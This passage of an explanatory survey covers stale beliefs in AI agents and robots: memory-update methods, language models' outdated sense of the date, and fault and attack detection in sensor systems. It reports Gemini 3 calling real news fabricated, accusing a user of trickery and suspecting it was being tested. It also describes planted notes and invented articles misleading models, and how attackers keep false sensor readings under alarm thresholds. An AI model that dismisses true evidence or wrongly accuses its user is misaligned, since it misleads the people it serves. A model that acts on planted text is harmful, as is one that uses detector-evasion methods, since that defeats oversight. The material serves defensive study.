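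Longer histories made this much worse. On 25 of the questions, GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy fell from 68% with about two conversations to 28% with about 48. Allowing a summary 24 times as long corrected four answers but made four others wrong, so accuracy stayed at 28%. Patel concludes that more memory doesn't solve the problem, but a test with only 25 questions could easily have missed a true improvement of 20 percentage points.

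Patel also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, by rewarding it for answering with the current value in artificial conversations. Its accuracy on real conversations rose from 9.0% to 16.7%, or from 7 correct answers to 13. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the numbers are small and come from a single training run. Patel also quotes OpenAI's own figures for how often ChatGPT succeeds in updating outdated context, which rose from 9.4% in 2024 to 75.1% in 2026.

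### Judging old notes when new evidence arrives

An agent can also deal with an old note at the moment it writes a new one. The simplest rule is to let the newest value overwrite the old. In *TEPA* (2026), this rule scored 0.890 on simple factual updates, the same as the paper's more elaborate method, while a memory that only added notes scored 0.583. (The rule also lets a planted note replace a true one.)

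An agent can overwrite an old note only if it recognises that a new one concerns the same fact. Murshed tried a program that looks for the subject's full name, and it worked almost perfectly as long as every note repeated the name. When later notes used short forms, such as "Ebrard" for Marcelo Ebrard, the search ranked the current fact first for only 17% of questions, down from 97%. Matching similar spellings raised this to 71%, and also applying that matching to the question raised it to 83%.

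Existing systems fail in other ways. Graphiti correctly marked most outdated notes as invalid, but its default search did not use the marks. That search ranked the current fact first for 35% of questions, which rose to 83% after Murshed changed it to use them. In a version of another method, ERASE, a language model reviews the stored notes most similar to each new one. Qwen2.5-14B, used as the reviewer, deleted so many notes about unrelated people and organisations that the search found no version of 13% of facts.

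None of this helps when the new note concerns something else entirely, like the broken leg. LightMem's difficulties in STALE began at this point. When new evidence arrived, the old note was often among the three most similar entries, but LightMem judged that only 3.3% of those old notes needed an update. Chao and colleagues therefore built CUPMem, which makes this judgment in four steps:

1. After each conversation, a language model extracts facts about the user's present situation and files each under a heading from a fixed list, such as health limitations or commuting.
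2. The system collects old notes that the new facts might affect. It looks under the same heading, under headings that common sense connects to it, and at a limited number of notes from elsewhere.
3. A language model decides whether to keep each old note, mark it as stale, replace it, or record that the current value is unknown. Stale notes stay in the store as history.
4. When a question arrives, the system checks what the question assumes and answers only from notes that are still active.

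In the cyclist's case, the system files the broken leg under health, which leads it to look under commuting. There it finds the note about the bike and marks it as stale. Since the user hasn't mentioned another way of getting to work, the system can record their current way as unknown.

With CUPMem, GPT-4o-mini scored 68.0% on STALE, compared with 8.7% without it. The gain was greatest on questions that assumed the old fact, where it scored 78% for direct conflicts and 75% for propagated ones. But on the tasks it scored only 32% and 43% respectively, well below Gemini-3.1-pro without a memory system. It recognised 91% of direct conflicts when asked about them, so the gap between recognising a conflict and acting on it was wider than for any model in the table. CUPMem also costs about 37 cents per scenario, compared with 2 cents for LightMem. Its fixed list of headings suits facts about a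 person's life better than, for example, the state of a software project.

A stronger model seems to narrow the gap. In *TRACE*, Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recast 60 propagated conflicts as the story of an agent returning to a team after an absence, then ran CUPMem on them with Qwen3.5-122B. CUPMem scored 85% on questions that assumed the old fact and 75% on the tasks, using about two million tokens per scenario.

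Xiong and colleagues' own system, TRACE, checks notes only when an agent returns to work, which takes a quarter of the tokens. It searches the events the agent missed for any that might undermine an old note, then checks each suspected pair of event and note separately. The table shows average scores over the three kinds of question, again for propagated conflicts.

| Model | Best of the simpler methods | TRACE |
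|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-flash | 70.3% | 88.8% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 30.0% | 52.3% |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 26.9% | 54.4% |

Even without TRACE, Gemini-3-flash did much better here than the larger Gemini-3.1-pro did in the original test, so the recast scenarios are probably easier. TRACE did not consistently improve results on a different set of tests, where the updates were explicit. None of these studies covers the strongest models of late 2026, so it is unclear how much of the problem remains for them.

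Marking a note as stale may also leave in place conclusions that the agent drew from it. If an assistant used the cycling habit to recommend a flat near a bike path, that recommendation needs rechecking too. *PACMI* (2026) records which notes depend on which and passes each correction on to the dependent notes. This made the stored notes more accurate, but it did not improve the final answers by a statistically significant amount at the scale tested.

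### Testing a note by acting on it

All of these remedies wait for contradicting evidence to turn up. Yin and Du's module, GLOVE, goes looking for it. Once the module has marked a note as doubtful, it repeats the action in question $\alpha$ times, deletes the old notes about that action and stores the fresh results. If the action has $K$ possible outcomes, the estimated probabilities will differ from the true ones by at most $\varepsilon$ in total, with probability at least $1-\delta$, provided that

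$$\alpha \ge \frac{2\,(K \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta))}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

If an action always has the same result, a single repeat is enough. If it succeeds only some of the time, the agent would need 220 repeats under the formula to learn the success rate to within ten percentage points with 95% confidence ($K = 2$, $\varepsilon = 0.2$, $\delta = 0.05$).

Yin and Du tested the module with GPT-4o on the ice grid and on a simulated shopping website, changing each environment twice. An agent that kept all its notes succeeded in 85% of attempts in both environments before the changes and in none afterwards. With GLOVE, it succeeded in 75% and 80% of attempts on the changed grids and in 85% and 95% on the changed websites. An agent whose memory let old notes fade with time succeeded in 20% of attempts on the changed websites.

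The extra steps were worth taking in another test on the grid, in which Yin and Du used Qwen3-30B and allowed every agent 310 moves after the changes. The agent with GLOVE spent 30 of them on checking and completed 31 crossings. The best agent without GLOVE, which periodically cleared its old notes, completed 18. The agent from the first section that always overwrote its old notes completed 16.

When repeating an action would be dangerous or impossible, GLOVE can use a slower mode that hides the doubtful note and waits until the agent happens to meet the same situation again. In this mode, the agent on the ice grid recovered at episodes 32 and 54 from the two changes, instead of at 26 and 45. Yin and Du also tested GLOVE on a real robot that had learned where to find a blue block in a cardboard maze. After they swapped the blue block with a green one, a robot with unchecked notes kept returning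 to the old spot, while the robot with GLOVE corrected its notes and found the blue block.

The method suits notes about what an action does, because an agent can repeat the action and check the result. An assistant can't test whether a user still cycles to work this way, so it has to ask or wait for the user to mention it.

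## Language models whose training knowledge is out of date

Even without notes, a language model has a reference model in its trained weights. The knowledge in the weights ends at the *training cutoff*, the date after which the developer added no new text. When the magazine Wired tested ChatGPT in January 2026, the version it used had a cutoff of September 2024, sixteen months earlier, according to CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026).

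A robot can compare the date on its map with a clock, but a language model has no built-in clock. Unless its input gives the date, the model can only guess it from what it learned in training. The training text mentions years after the cutoff mostly in forecasts, plans and fiction, so a real news report from a year after the cutoff looks more like a story set in the future than like the news the model learned from.

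### The stated year and the implied year

A model can give two different answers about what year it is, depending on how one asks. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* They gave each model the start of a sentence, such as "In 1960 there", and looked at the verb it predicted next. The *implied year* is the first year for which forms like "is" and "will" are more probable than "was" and "were". On average, the implied year was within 0.85 years of the cutoff in 13 models that had completed only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict ordinary text.

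The *stated year* is the model's answer to a direct question. It comes mainly from *fine-tuning*, a later stage in which the developer trains the model on example prompts and responses so that it behaves as an assistant. Before fine-tuning, the small model OLMo2-1B gave answers that averaged 2011 and varied by about 15 years. After fine-tuning, it always answered 2023. When van Adrichem and colleagues added 200 to every year in the fine-tuning examples, the stated year became 2223, but the implied year was still 2022.

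A user's post from April 2025, *Gemini 2.5 Time dysfunction continues*, describes an example. Google's model correctly gave the date as 3 April 2025, then criticised the user's document for treating events from January to March 2025 as past.

### Gemini 3 and the invented future

In the best-known case, in November 2025, Google's Gemini 3, whose training data ended in 2024, denied that it was 2025. When the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy showed it news articles and images, it called them fabricated, according to Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025), and accused him of trickery, according to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*. Once he switched on its search tool, the model accepted the date and apologised. BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued* quotes it as "suffering from a massive case of temporal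 shock".

The model had some reason to be suspicious, since all its evidence came from the person whose claim it doubted. But a model can stay suspicious even after it searches. In February 2026, a user read the reasoning Gemini 3 Pro wrote before its answers. When asked who led the US Department of War, the model gave the right name, but only after dismissing the search results as satire or an alternate reality. For another question, it concluded that the results were probably simulated and that somebody was testing how it handled news from the future. The prompt gave the correct date, which the model took as further evidence of a test. It still reached a reasonable answer nearly every time, after a lot of wasted reasoning.

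More search results can't settle the matter for a model that reasons like this. Suppose it starts with a 99% probability that it is still 2024 and 1% that it is 2026. If it is 2026, search results about 2026 are certain to turn up. If it is 2024, let there be a 5% chance that somebody is feeding the model invented ones. Then

$$P(\text{2024} \mid \text{results}) = \frac{0.99 \times 0.05}{0.99 \times 0.05 + 0.01 \times 1} = 0.83.$$

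Ten more pages of results would leave this figure at 83%, because a thorough test would include those pages too. The imagined test explains away the results, just as the passer-by explained away the robot's short readings.

The model's prior probability for 2024 was too high. Google released Gemini 3 more than ten months after the model's training knowledge ended, so hardly anyone could have been talking to it in 2024. If the model had started with a 1% probability for 2024, the same results would have reduced that to 0.05%.

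### Where the disbelief comes from

One explanation is that the pretraining text contains little real news about later years. Another is reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. Many of these tasks are artificial, so the model may learn to expect invented situations. A third explanation is that training a model to resist manipulation may also make it resist true accounts that sound strange, because attackers often try to take over a model by giving it a false account of its situation.

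In 2026, Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* tested versions of two Gemini models that had been given supervised fine-tuning (SFT) after pretraining, but no reinforcement learning. On a range of safety tests, these versions behaved much like the finished products. In a follow-up the same year, Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, a version of Gemini 3 Flash with SFT but no reinforcement learning also showed date disbelief, so reinforcement learning of that particular model is not needed to produce the behaviour.

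The follow-up measured date disbelief with 800 prompts that asked for summaries of documents dated 2026. An automatic rater counted how often the model expressed doubt, in its reasoning or its answer, that it was 2026. The researchers then fine-tuned the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from the training set of Olmo 3, an open model without this habit. The habit appeared when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the example responses, but not when the same prompts were paired with the responses used to train Olmo. Responses from two Chinese models, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1, also moved the fine-tuned model's score towards that of the model that wrote them.

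In 734 of the 10,000 prompts, the Gemini or Olmo response mentioned a date. The researchers changed the treatment of these prompts separately from the rest:

| Responses to the 734 date prompts | Responses to the other prompts | Date disbelief |
|---|---|---|
| From Gemini | From Olmo's training set | Yes |
| From Olmo's training set | From Gemini | No |
| Prompts removed | From Gemini | Yes, almost unchanged |

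Replacing the examples helped, but deleting them hardly did. Google DeepMind suggests that date disbelief comes most strongly from the date prompts but also fits the character that the remaining Gemini responses convey. On this explanation, if nothing in training shows the model how to react to a late date, it reacts as that character would. The researchers don't yet know which features of those responses are responsible.

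These results make it unlikely that pretraining alone causes the behaviour, since the same pretrained model lost it when the responses changed. But the rater counted only doubts that the model expressed, so pretraining may still supply the outdated sense of the date, while fine-tuning determines whether the model argues about it. The experiments also trace the habit only to the model that wrote the responses. They don't show where that model got it, and reinforcement learning and training against manipulation are both possible sources. The tests used one student model and Olmo's prompts, so the relative importance of the causes could be different in Google's full training process.

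Models from other companies also show date disbelief. A reader who commented on Google DeepMind's post ran a quick test of two of Google's open Gemma models and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, and found that the Gemma models showed date disbelief, but not much more than Qwen. The comment gives no figures, and the reader didn't have the 800 prompts. *Who won the Nobel Peace Prize?* (Earp, 2026) describes a similar problem with ChatGPT 5.2, which stuck to a false claim about recent history when Earp asked why María Corina Machado had won the prize.

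### When supplied text contradicts the model

Unlike the models in these stories, language models in controlled tests more often accept text that conflicts with their training than reject it. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) put one false sentence before each of 450 questions, such as one naming the wrong director of a film. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%.

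The models resisted more if they had already answered the question. When the false sentence came afterwards, from a new, conflicting source, Claude's figure fell to 85.1% and GPT-5.5's to 84.0%. The models also held on to well-known facts more firmly. In the paper's statistical model, the odds that Claude gives up its answer fall by about 59% if ten times as many people read the subject's Wikipedia page. This is a problem for a stale model because the facts it learned most thoroughly may include some that have since changed, such as who leads a country.

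Earlier studies seemed to disagree about how often models keep their trained answer when given text that contradicts it. In one from 2021, models kept their answer about 47% of the time, while in another they followed the text about 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata attributes the gap to the quality of the text. The first study swapped a name in an existing passage, so the remaining details still pointed to the original answer, while the second used fluent passages that fitted the new one.

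Instructions about which source to use matter too, but models don't follow them reliably. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) gave GPT-5.2 multiple-choice questions, each with a passage, and told it whether to rely on its own knowledge or the passage. When told to rely on its own knowledge, it scored 89.2% if the passage agreed with that knowledge, 71.8% if the passage contradicted it implausibly, and 33.7% if the contradiction was plausible. When it was told to rely on the passage alone, an implausible contradiction lowered its score by about 31 points.

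So the same model can accept false text and reject true text, and in both cases its response seems to depend on how plausible the text is. This works badly for events after the training cutoff, because the model assesses plausibility using outdated knowledge. A real but surprising event may therefore seem less plausible than an unremarkable made-up one.

### News that current models can't check

In *One Fabrication Is Enough*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) found both reactions in more recent models. They collected real news from February to August 2026, after the models' knowledge ended, and added invented articles. They then showed four models one passage at a time, with the date, and asked whether the passage was fabricated.

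| Model | Genuine passages called fabricated | Invented passages called fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 53% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 | 42% | 100% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 20% | 92% |

Overall, the models called 98% of the invented passages fabricated, but also 46% of the genuine ones. If one passage in a hundred is fabricated, a passage that the models call fabricated has only about a 2% chance of being so. The models do have some ability to tell the difference, since they picked the right passage 94% of the time when told that exactly one of five was fabricated.

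They made little use of this ability when forecasting. Zhang and Stadie put an invented article at the top of the material for questions about share prices and about sports, politics and the economy. Among forecasts that had originally disagreed with the article, 82% of those about shares and 74% of the others switched to agree with it. A closer look at the share forecasts found that 95% gave the invented event as their reason, and only 6% of the explanations questioned whether it had happened. A genuine article in the same position changed far fewer decisions (22% against 64% for shares), so the models weren't just reacting to an extra document.

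*The Corroboration Illusion* (2026) describes a model that put the chance of the cryptocurrency company Tether being insolvent in 2025 at 15%, then at 95% after it was given five invented articles about missing reserves. By Bayes' rule, that change is justified only if the five articles together are about 108 times as likely to appear when Tether is failing as when it isn't. Genuine but misleading coverage also made the model's forecasts much worse, so the paper suggests that the model treats any text on the topic as strong evidence.

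How a model treats a news article therefore depends heavily on the task. Asking whether an article is fabricated draws the model's attention to everything unfamiliar in it, which includes most real news from after the training cutoff. Asking for a forecast doesn't raise the question of fabrication. These results come from models in use in 2026, though not the strongest ones available by the end of that year.

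### Telling the model the date

The simplest remedy is to put the date in the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's first message. Google advises developers who use Gemini 3 Flash to give it the current year and its own cutoff. This usually corrects the stated year. Van Adrichem and colleagues trained OLMo2-1B with a date in its system prompt. The model then repeated whatever year they put there 94.6% of the time, for years from 1900 to 2250, but the implied year matched only 1.7% of the time. Results for the implied year varied widely among other models and did not improve steadily with size. The match rate was 53% for the best, Qwen3.5-27B, but only 1% for Qwen3.5-9B.

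Those percentages probably understate how well the remedy works. Most of the years in the test are decades or centuries from the cutoff, but an assistant needs to move its date by only a year or two. In one of the few examples the paper lists individually, the prompt gave the year as 2029 and the implied year became 2029. The test also covered only verbs, so how much an outdated implied year harms a model's work is unclear.

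Developers can go further and tell the model to treat the text it receives as its only source. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* recommends this because the model may fall back on its training data when the text contradicts real-world facts. The instruction should make the model less likely to rely on outdated training data, but it also removes what little resistance the model had to false articles planted in the text.

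### Searching for newer information

A model with a search tool can look for evidence itself, but it has to decide to search. Hours after the United States captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, Wired asked several assistants about it. ChatGPT replied that the capture hadn't happened. When researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center asked the same question two days later, ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. The developer is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR) concludes that the fault lay in how ChatGPT decides when to search.

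Searching takes time and computing power, so an automatic system decides which questions need it. That system can wrongly treat the trained knowledge as enough, and the assistant then never gets the evidence that would correct it, as happened to the agent on the ice grid. Perplexity, a search assistant, also denied the capture. A spokesperson said its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and given it fewer resources. Marcus notes in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Google got the story right.

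An agent that searches more is also more likely to find false articles. Zhang and Stadie hid an invented article in a news archive. A forecaster that searched once found it in 17% of runs, while their copies of two leading forecasting systems, which run many searches for each question, found it in about 90%.

### Training the model to expect a gap

Training could correct the prior directly, so that the model treats its knowledge as a year or two old. The year-shifting experiment gives some support for this. When van Adrichem and colleagues moved the years in the fine-tuning examples forward so that 2023 became 2029, the stated year became 2030 and the implied year 2029. When 2023 became 2041, the stated year was 2041 and the implied year 2040. The method failed for large shifts, such as the one to 2223, but assistants don't need shifts that large. It can't be used as it stands, though, because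 adding six to every year also teaches the model false historical dates, such as 1072 for the Battle of Hastings.

Editing the weights directly was less useful. In all eight cases, an edit aimed at the implied year brought that year to within six years of the target but left the stated year at 2022 or 2023.

Google DeepMind's experiment suggests a more practical method: write good responses to prompts that mention late dates, and use them to replace the bad ones. In the test, this took about 7% of the examples. A good response might note that the document is newer than the model's training data and then summarize it. But the researchers measured only whether the model stopped expressing doubt about the date, not whether it became easier to fool with invented news.

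## Telling a changed world from a bad sensor or planted evidence

A robot that finds a large residual faces much the same problem as a language model that can't tell real news from invented news. If the robot's map puts a wall at 10.0 m and its sensor returns 10.3 m, the wall may have moved, but the reading could also come from a faulty sensor, a wrong estimate of the robot's own position, a wrong sampling model or deliberate deception. The robot can't separate these causes from a single reading, but it often can from several, because most of the causes leave different patterns across sensors, places and time.

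| Cause | Which sensors disagree with the map | Where | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed world | All that can detect the change | Only at the changed spot | From some moment between two visits onwards |
| Faulty sensor | That sensor only | Everywhere the robot goes | From the moment of the fault, sometimes on and off |
| Wrong position estimate | All sensors on the robot | Nearly everything in view | Until the robot finds its true position |
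| Wrong sampling model | All sensors of that type | Wherever the model is wrong, such as near glass | Whenever those conditions return |
| Deception | Those the deceiver can influence | Wherever the deceiver chooses | Whenever the deceiver chooses |

Suppose the robot measures the wall behind it as well as the wall ahead. These are the residuals for three possible causes, ignoring noise:

| Cause | Wall ahead | Wall behind |
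|---|---|---|
| The wall ahead has moved back by 0.3 m | +0.3 m | 0 |
| The sensor reads 0.3 m too long | +0.3 m | +0.3 m |
| The robot is 0.3 m further back than it believes | +0.3 m | −0.3 m |

One extra measurement therefore separates three causes that had looked identical, but it doesn't prove which one is right. If builders had moved both walls back by 0.3 m, the robot would get the same readings as it would from the faulty sensor. It concludes that the sensor is faulty because one fault is more likely than two matching building jobs.

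If the sampling model is wrong, for example because the noise is twice as large as assumed, the residuals vary too much in both directions. The scatter check described earlier can detect this.

### Spare satellites

Aviation has a well-developed method for this kind of diagnosis, called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM), which the *ARAIM milestone 2 report* traces to the late 1980s. A satellite navigation receiver measures its distance to each satellite from the travel time of a signal. Inside GNSS's *GPS EASY Suite II* explains that the receiver has to work out four unknowns from these distances: its three coordinates and its clock error. Any measurements beyond four can serve as a check.

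Joerger and Pervan (2016), in *Fault Detection and Exclusion Using Solution Separation and Chi-Squared ARAIM*, give the number of satellites that a receiver needs if it uses one system, such as GPS, and at most one satellite is faulty:

- With four satellites, it can compute a position. Four measurements and four unknowns always fit exactly, so a fault leaves no residual.
- With five, it can detect a fault, because the measurements no longer agree. But it can't tell which satellite is faulty, because leaving out any of the five leaves four, which fit exactly.
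- With six, it can also exclude the faulty one. Leaving out the faulty satellite leaves five that agree, while leaving out a good one leaves five that don't.

The distance to a wall is only one unknown, so an agent needs one source to estimate it, two to detect a conflict, and three to identify which source is wrong. With only a map and a range sensor, the agent can detect a conflict but can't attribute it, which is why swapping the map and the sensor did not change the size of $z$ in the earlier test.

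To run the check, the receiver computes its position $\hat{x}_0$ from all the satellites, then a position $\hat{x}_k$ without satellite $k$, for each satellite in turn. It raises an alarm if

$$|\hat{x}_0 - \hat{x}_k| \ge T_k \quad \text{for any } k.$$

For an ordinary least-squares estimate, the variance of this difference is $\sigma_k^2 - \sigma_0^2$, where $\sigma_k$ and $\sigma_0$ are the standard deviations of the two positions. An engineer can therefore set $T_k$ for a chosen rate of false alarms. After an alarm, the receiver repeats the test on each reduced set. If a reduced set passes, the receiver can exclude the satellite left out of that set and continue. If none passes, the mission stops.

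The robot now has a third source, a depth camera. The map, range sensor and camera each have a standard deviation of 0.05 m. As before, the map gives 10.00 m and the range sensor gives 10.30 m. The robot leaves out one source and compares the other two. The table gives their difference in standard deviations, and the robot accepts the pair if the difference is below 3.

| Camera reading | Without the map | Without the range sensor | Without the camera | Conclusion |
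|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.28 m | 0.3 | 4.0 | 4.2 | The map is wrong |
| 10.02 m | 4.0 | 0.3 | 4.2 | The range sensor is wrong |
| 10.15 m | 2.1 | 2.1 | 4.2 | Undecided |

In the last row, dropping either the map or the range sensor would restore agreement. Joerger and Pervan say it may be safer not to exclude anything in such cases.

The receiver also computes a bound on its position error, called the *protection level* (PL). For one coordinate, the textbook chapter *Advanced RAIM* defines it by

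$$2\,Q\!\left(\frac{\text{PL}}{\sigma_0}\right) + \sum_k p_k\, Q\!\left(\frac{\text{PL} - T_k}{\sigma_k}\right) = P_{\max},$$

where $Q(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal value exceeds $z$, $p_k$ is the prior probability of fault $k$, and $P_{\max}$ is the permitted probability of an error beyond the bound without an alarm. The first term covers ordinary noise. The others cover faults that are slightly too small to raise an alarm. Such a fault can have pulled the full estimate at most $T_k$ away from the estimate that leaves out the faulty source, and that estimate has its own error of $\sigma_k$.

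In the wall example, suppose each of the three sources has a 1% chance of being wrong and $P_{\max}$ is one in a thousand. The bound is then 13 cm, compared with 9.5 cm if the robot ignored possible faults. For aircraft approaches down to 200 feet above the ground, the limit on vertical error is 35 m and the permitted risk is two in ten million per approach.

More sources make faults easier to diagnose but also more frequent. The four global satellite systems together can put 25 to 35 satellites in view. Joerger and Pervan assume each has a fault probability of one in 100,000, so with 30 satellites the chance that at least one is faulty is about 3 in 10,000. That is about 150 times their limit on interrupted approaches, which is 2 in a million. A receiver therefore can't abandon the approach at every fault. It has to exclude satellites and continue, which risks excluding a good satellite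 and keeping the bad one. Advanced RAIM, which combines several satellite systems, was still a proposal in 2023, though six groups had programmed its reference algorithm, according to *Implementation of the Baseline Advanced RAIM User Algorithm* (2023).

### Errors that sources share

A redundancy check can fail completely when several sources have the same error. *Advanced RAIM* calls a fault *wide* if it affects several satellites of one system together. In the worst case, the wrong measurements are perfectly consistent with a wrong position. The Russian system GLONASS has had two wide faults. One occurred when successive adjustments to the reference clock left some satellites on one time reference and the rest on another.

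A second satellite system helps, because a wide fault in one will make the two disagree. But Joerger and Pervan note that a receiver with only two systems can't exclude a wide fault. As with the map and the range sensor, comparing two sources can reveal a problem but not which source is wrong.

The three-source test of the wall has this weakness too. The range sensor and the camera are both mounted on the robot, so comparing either reading with the map depends on the robot's position estimate. If the robot is 0.3 m further back than estimated, both readings will be 0.3 m longer than the map predicts, and the test will reject a correct map with high confidence. Comparing the two sensors can reveal a fault in one of them, but not an error in the position estimate they share.

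### Testing each source against the rest

Statisticians use a similar leave-one-out test when they combine several sources about something that nobody can observe directly, such as the number of people with influenza. Yang and colleagues, whose paper came up earlier for its comparison of two sources, developed a more general version. They set one source aside, fit the model to the others, and use the result as a prior for the source they set aside. Then they add an adjustable parameter $\alpha$ to the prior, for example one that widens it, and compute a *score*,

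$$S_\alpha = \left.\frac{d}{d\alpha} \log p(\theta \mid \alpha)\right|_{\alpha = \alpha_0},$$

where $\theta$ comes from the posterior and $\alpha_0$ gives the original prior. If the score is unusually large, widening the prior would make the source much more plausible, so the source and the rest probably conflict. To judge what is unusual, they compute the same score for values of $\theta$ drawn from the prior itself. They repeat this for many draws and combine the results into one figure, where a low value indicates conflict.

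In a simulation with five groups of ten readings, Yang and colleagues shifted one group far from the others. The combined figure was 0.003 for that group and at least 0.86 for each of the others. They also applied the method to UK data on the third wave of the 2009 influenza pandemic, drawn from general practitioners, hospitals, intensive-care units and death records. The lowest figure, 0.06, was for intensive-care admissions of people aged 65 and over. The figure for deaths was 1.00 in every age group.

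This shows where the disagreement is but not its cause. Yang and colleagues say it could come from the intensive-care data, from the hospital data next to them in the model, or from an assumption such as an overconfident prior. They suggest then relaxing the suspected assumption to see whether the conflict goes away.

### Finding one's position with and without the map

A robot can test its map in the same way, by computing its position once with the map and once without. In the earlier example of the bare corridor, the end wall has moved a metre closer, and a robot that trusts its map wrongly concludes that it has rolled a metre further than it has. Suppose its wheel sensors drift by 1% of the distance travelled, so that after 20 m their position estimate has a standard deviation of 0.2 m. If the map and the range sensor each have a standard deviation of 0.05 m, as above, adding the map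 moves the estimated position forward by 0.89 m. By the variance formula for satellites, that shift is 4.7 standard deviations, far too much for wheel drift to explain.

After 200 m without another fix, the wheel estimate would have a standard deviation of 2 m, and the same change in the wall would produce a difference of only half a standard deviation. The comparison therefore works only over short stretches or with a source that doesn't use the map and doesn't drift, such as satellite navigation outdoors.

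An agent can also find a faulty map by comparing several maps of the same area. Tanaka's *Fault-Diagnosing DCN-SLAM for 3D Change Object Detection* describes systems that keep maps from different seasons or times of day and train a separate place-recognition program on each. If one program's answer for the current scan differs greatly from the others', its map is probably at fault. Tanaka extends this to a single map by hiding different parts of the scan from one program. If the program recognises the place from most parts but not from one, that part probably contains the change. In tests on a university campus across four seasons, the method worked best when each part was small.

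Old maps can share an error, though. If a building came down last week, five maps from last year will all still show it, and an agent that goes by majority vote will discard the one new map that is right.

### Planted evidence

The faults so far have been accidental, but a deceiver can make several sources wrong in the same way and can copy any of the patterns in the first table. Because the agent updates its model, anyone who can supply enough contradicting evidence can make it drop a correct one. In the three-source test, someone who controlled the range sensor and the camera could get an accurate map excluded, and the two false sources left would agree perfectly.

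Jovanov and Pajic (2017) note in *Relaxing Integrity Requirements for Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* that some estimators designed to resist attack need at least half of the sensors to be free of tampering. Attackers can insert false data through the network that carries the readings or through a sensor's surroundings, for example by faking satellite signals.

An attacker who fully controls the robot's range readings can also falsify them without triggering an alarm. With sensor noise of 0.2 m, the three-sigma rule allows a lasting error of just under 0.6 m. A CUSUM with $k = 0.5$ adds up small errors, so after a brief initial burst of larger errors, it allows a lasting error of only 0.1 m.

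The harm depends on what the agent does with the false readings. Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, derive upper limits on how far false readings can push a controlled system without raising any alarm. They find a lower limit for a CUSUM than for a test that uses one reading at a time. But a limit exists only if errors in the system die out by themselves. If each step keeps a fraction $a$ of the previous error and the false reading adds $d$, the error levels off at

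$$\frac{d}{1 - a}.$$

With $d = 0.1$ m and $a = 0.9$, that is 1 m. With $a = 1$, nothing removes old errors and the total grows without limit.

A robot that keeps updating its map can be misled gradually. Suppose it moves the mapped wall halfway to each new reading, as the robot with the slowly moving partition did. False readings that stay 10 cm beyond the current map raise no alarm and shift the wall by 5 cm per visit, or 2.6 m after a year of weekly visits. If the robot also runs a CUSUM against the surveyor's original measurement, the alarm goes off on the seventh visit, when the map is off by 30 cm. To avoid that alarm, a deceiver who knows about the check has to keep the false readings within about 10 cm of the original measurement indefinitely.

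These limits assume that the deceiver avoids every alarm. *Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks* (2017) warns that an attacker who instead raises alarms at the normal false-alarm rate can cause arbitrarily large errors unless the system has further checks. An operator who is used to one false alarm a day should look at the size of the residual as well as the number of alarms, because the number alone doesn't limit how wrong the readings can be.

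In *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016) propose comparing detectors by the average time between false alarms and the most harm an undetected attack can do per unit of time. The usual measure, the share of attacks caught, is useless against an attacker who adapts to evade detection, because that share is then zero by definition. In their experiments, which included a small working water-treatment plant, tests that accumulate evidence over several readings limited the harm much better than single-reading tests with the same rate of false alarms. More accurate models of the plant also helped, but in one of the processes tested, even the best model only slowed the attacker down.

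### Readings that nobody could have altered

An agent can more easily tell a changed world from planted evidence if it knows that some of its readings are genuine. A sensor can attach a *message authentication code*, a short tag computed from the reading and a secret key, which lets the receiver detect whether the reading was altered on the way. A simple network may not have room for a tag on every message. For example, a message on the standard network in cars holds only 64 bits, which leaves little room for one.

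Jovanov and Pajic prove that authenticating only some sensor messages is enough to limit the harm from false readings. Even if the attacker knows in advance which messages will carry an authentication tag, either the error in the system's estimate stays bounded or the attacker risks detection. The attacker has to let the true value through whenever there is a tag, which exposes the drift built up since the last one. If false readings move the wall on the map by 5 cm per visit, a genuine reading after ten visits will differ from the map by half a metre, or 2.5 standard deviations of sensor noise. In three case studies on cars, control remained satisfactory with tags on fewer than 10% of messages.

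A tag shows where a reading came from and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the reading is true. A miscalibrated sensor will attach valid tags to its wrong readings, and so will a working sensor if somebody has changed its surroundings to produce false readings.

### The same report from two sources

Suppose a delivery robot's map shows an open corridor, and the robot gives a 1% probability to the corridor having closed since the last survey. It then receives a message saying that the corridor is closed. If this is true, the message had a 90% chance of arriving, whoever sent it. What differs between sources is the chance of receiving the message when the corridor is open. Let this be 0.1% for a signed message from the building's maintenance office and 20% for an unsigned message on a channel that anybody can use. By Bayes' rule,

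$$P(\text{closed} \mid \text{signed}) = \frac{0.01 \times 0.9}{0.01 \times 0.9 + 0.99 \times 0.001} = 0.90,$$

$$P(\text{closed} \mid \text{unsigned}) = \frac{0.01 \times 0.9}{0.01 \times 0.9 + 0.99 \times 0.2} = 0.04.$$

The robot should change its mind in the first case and keep its map in the second, although the words are identical.

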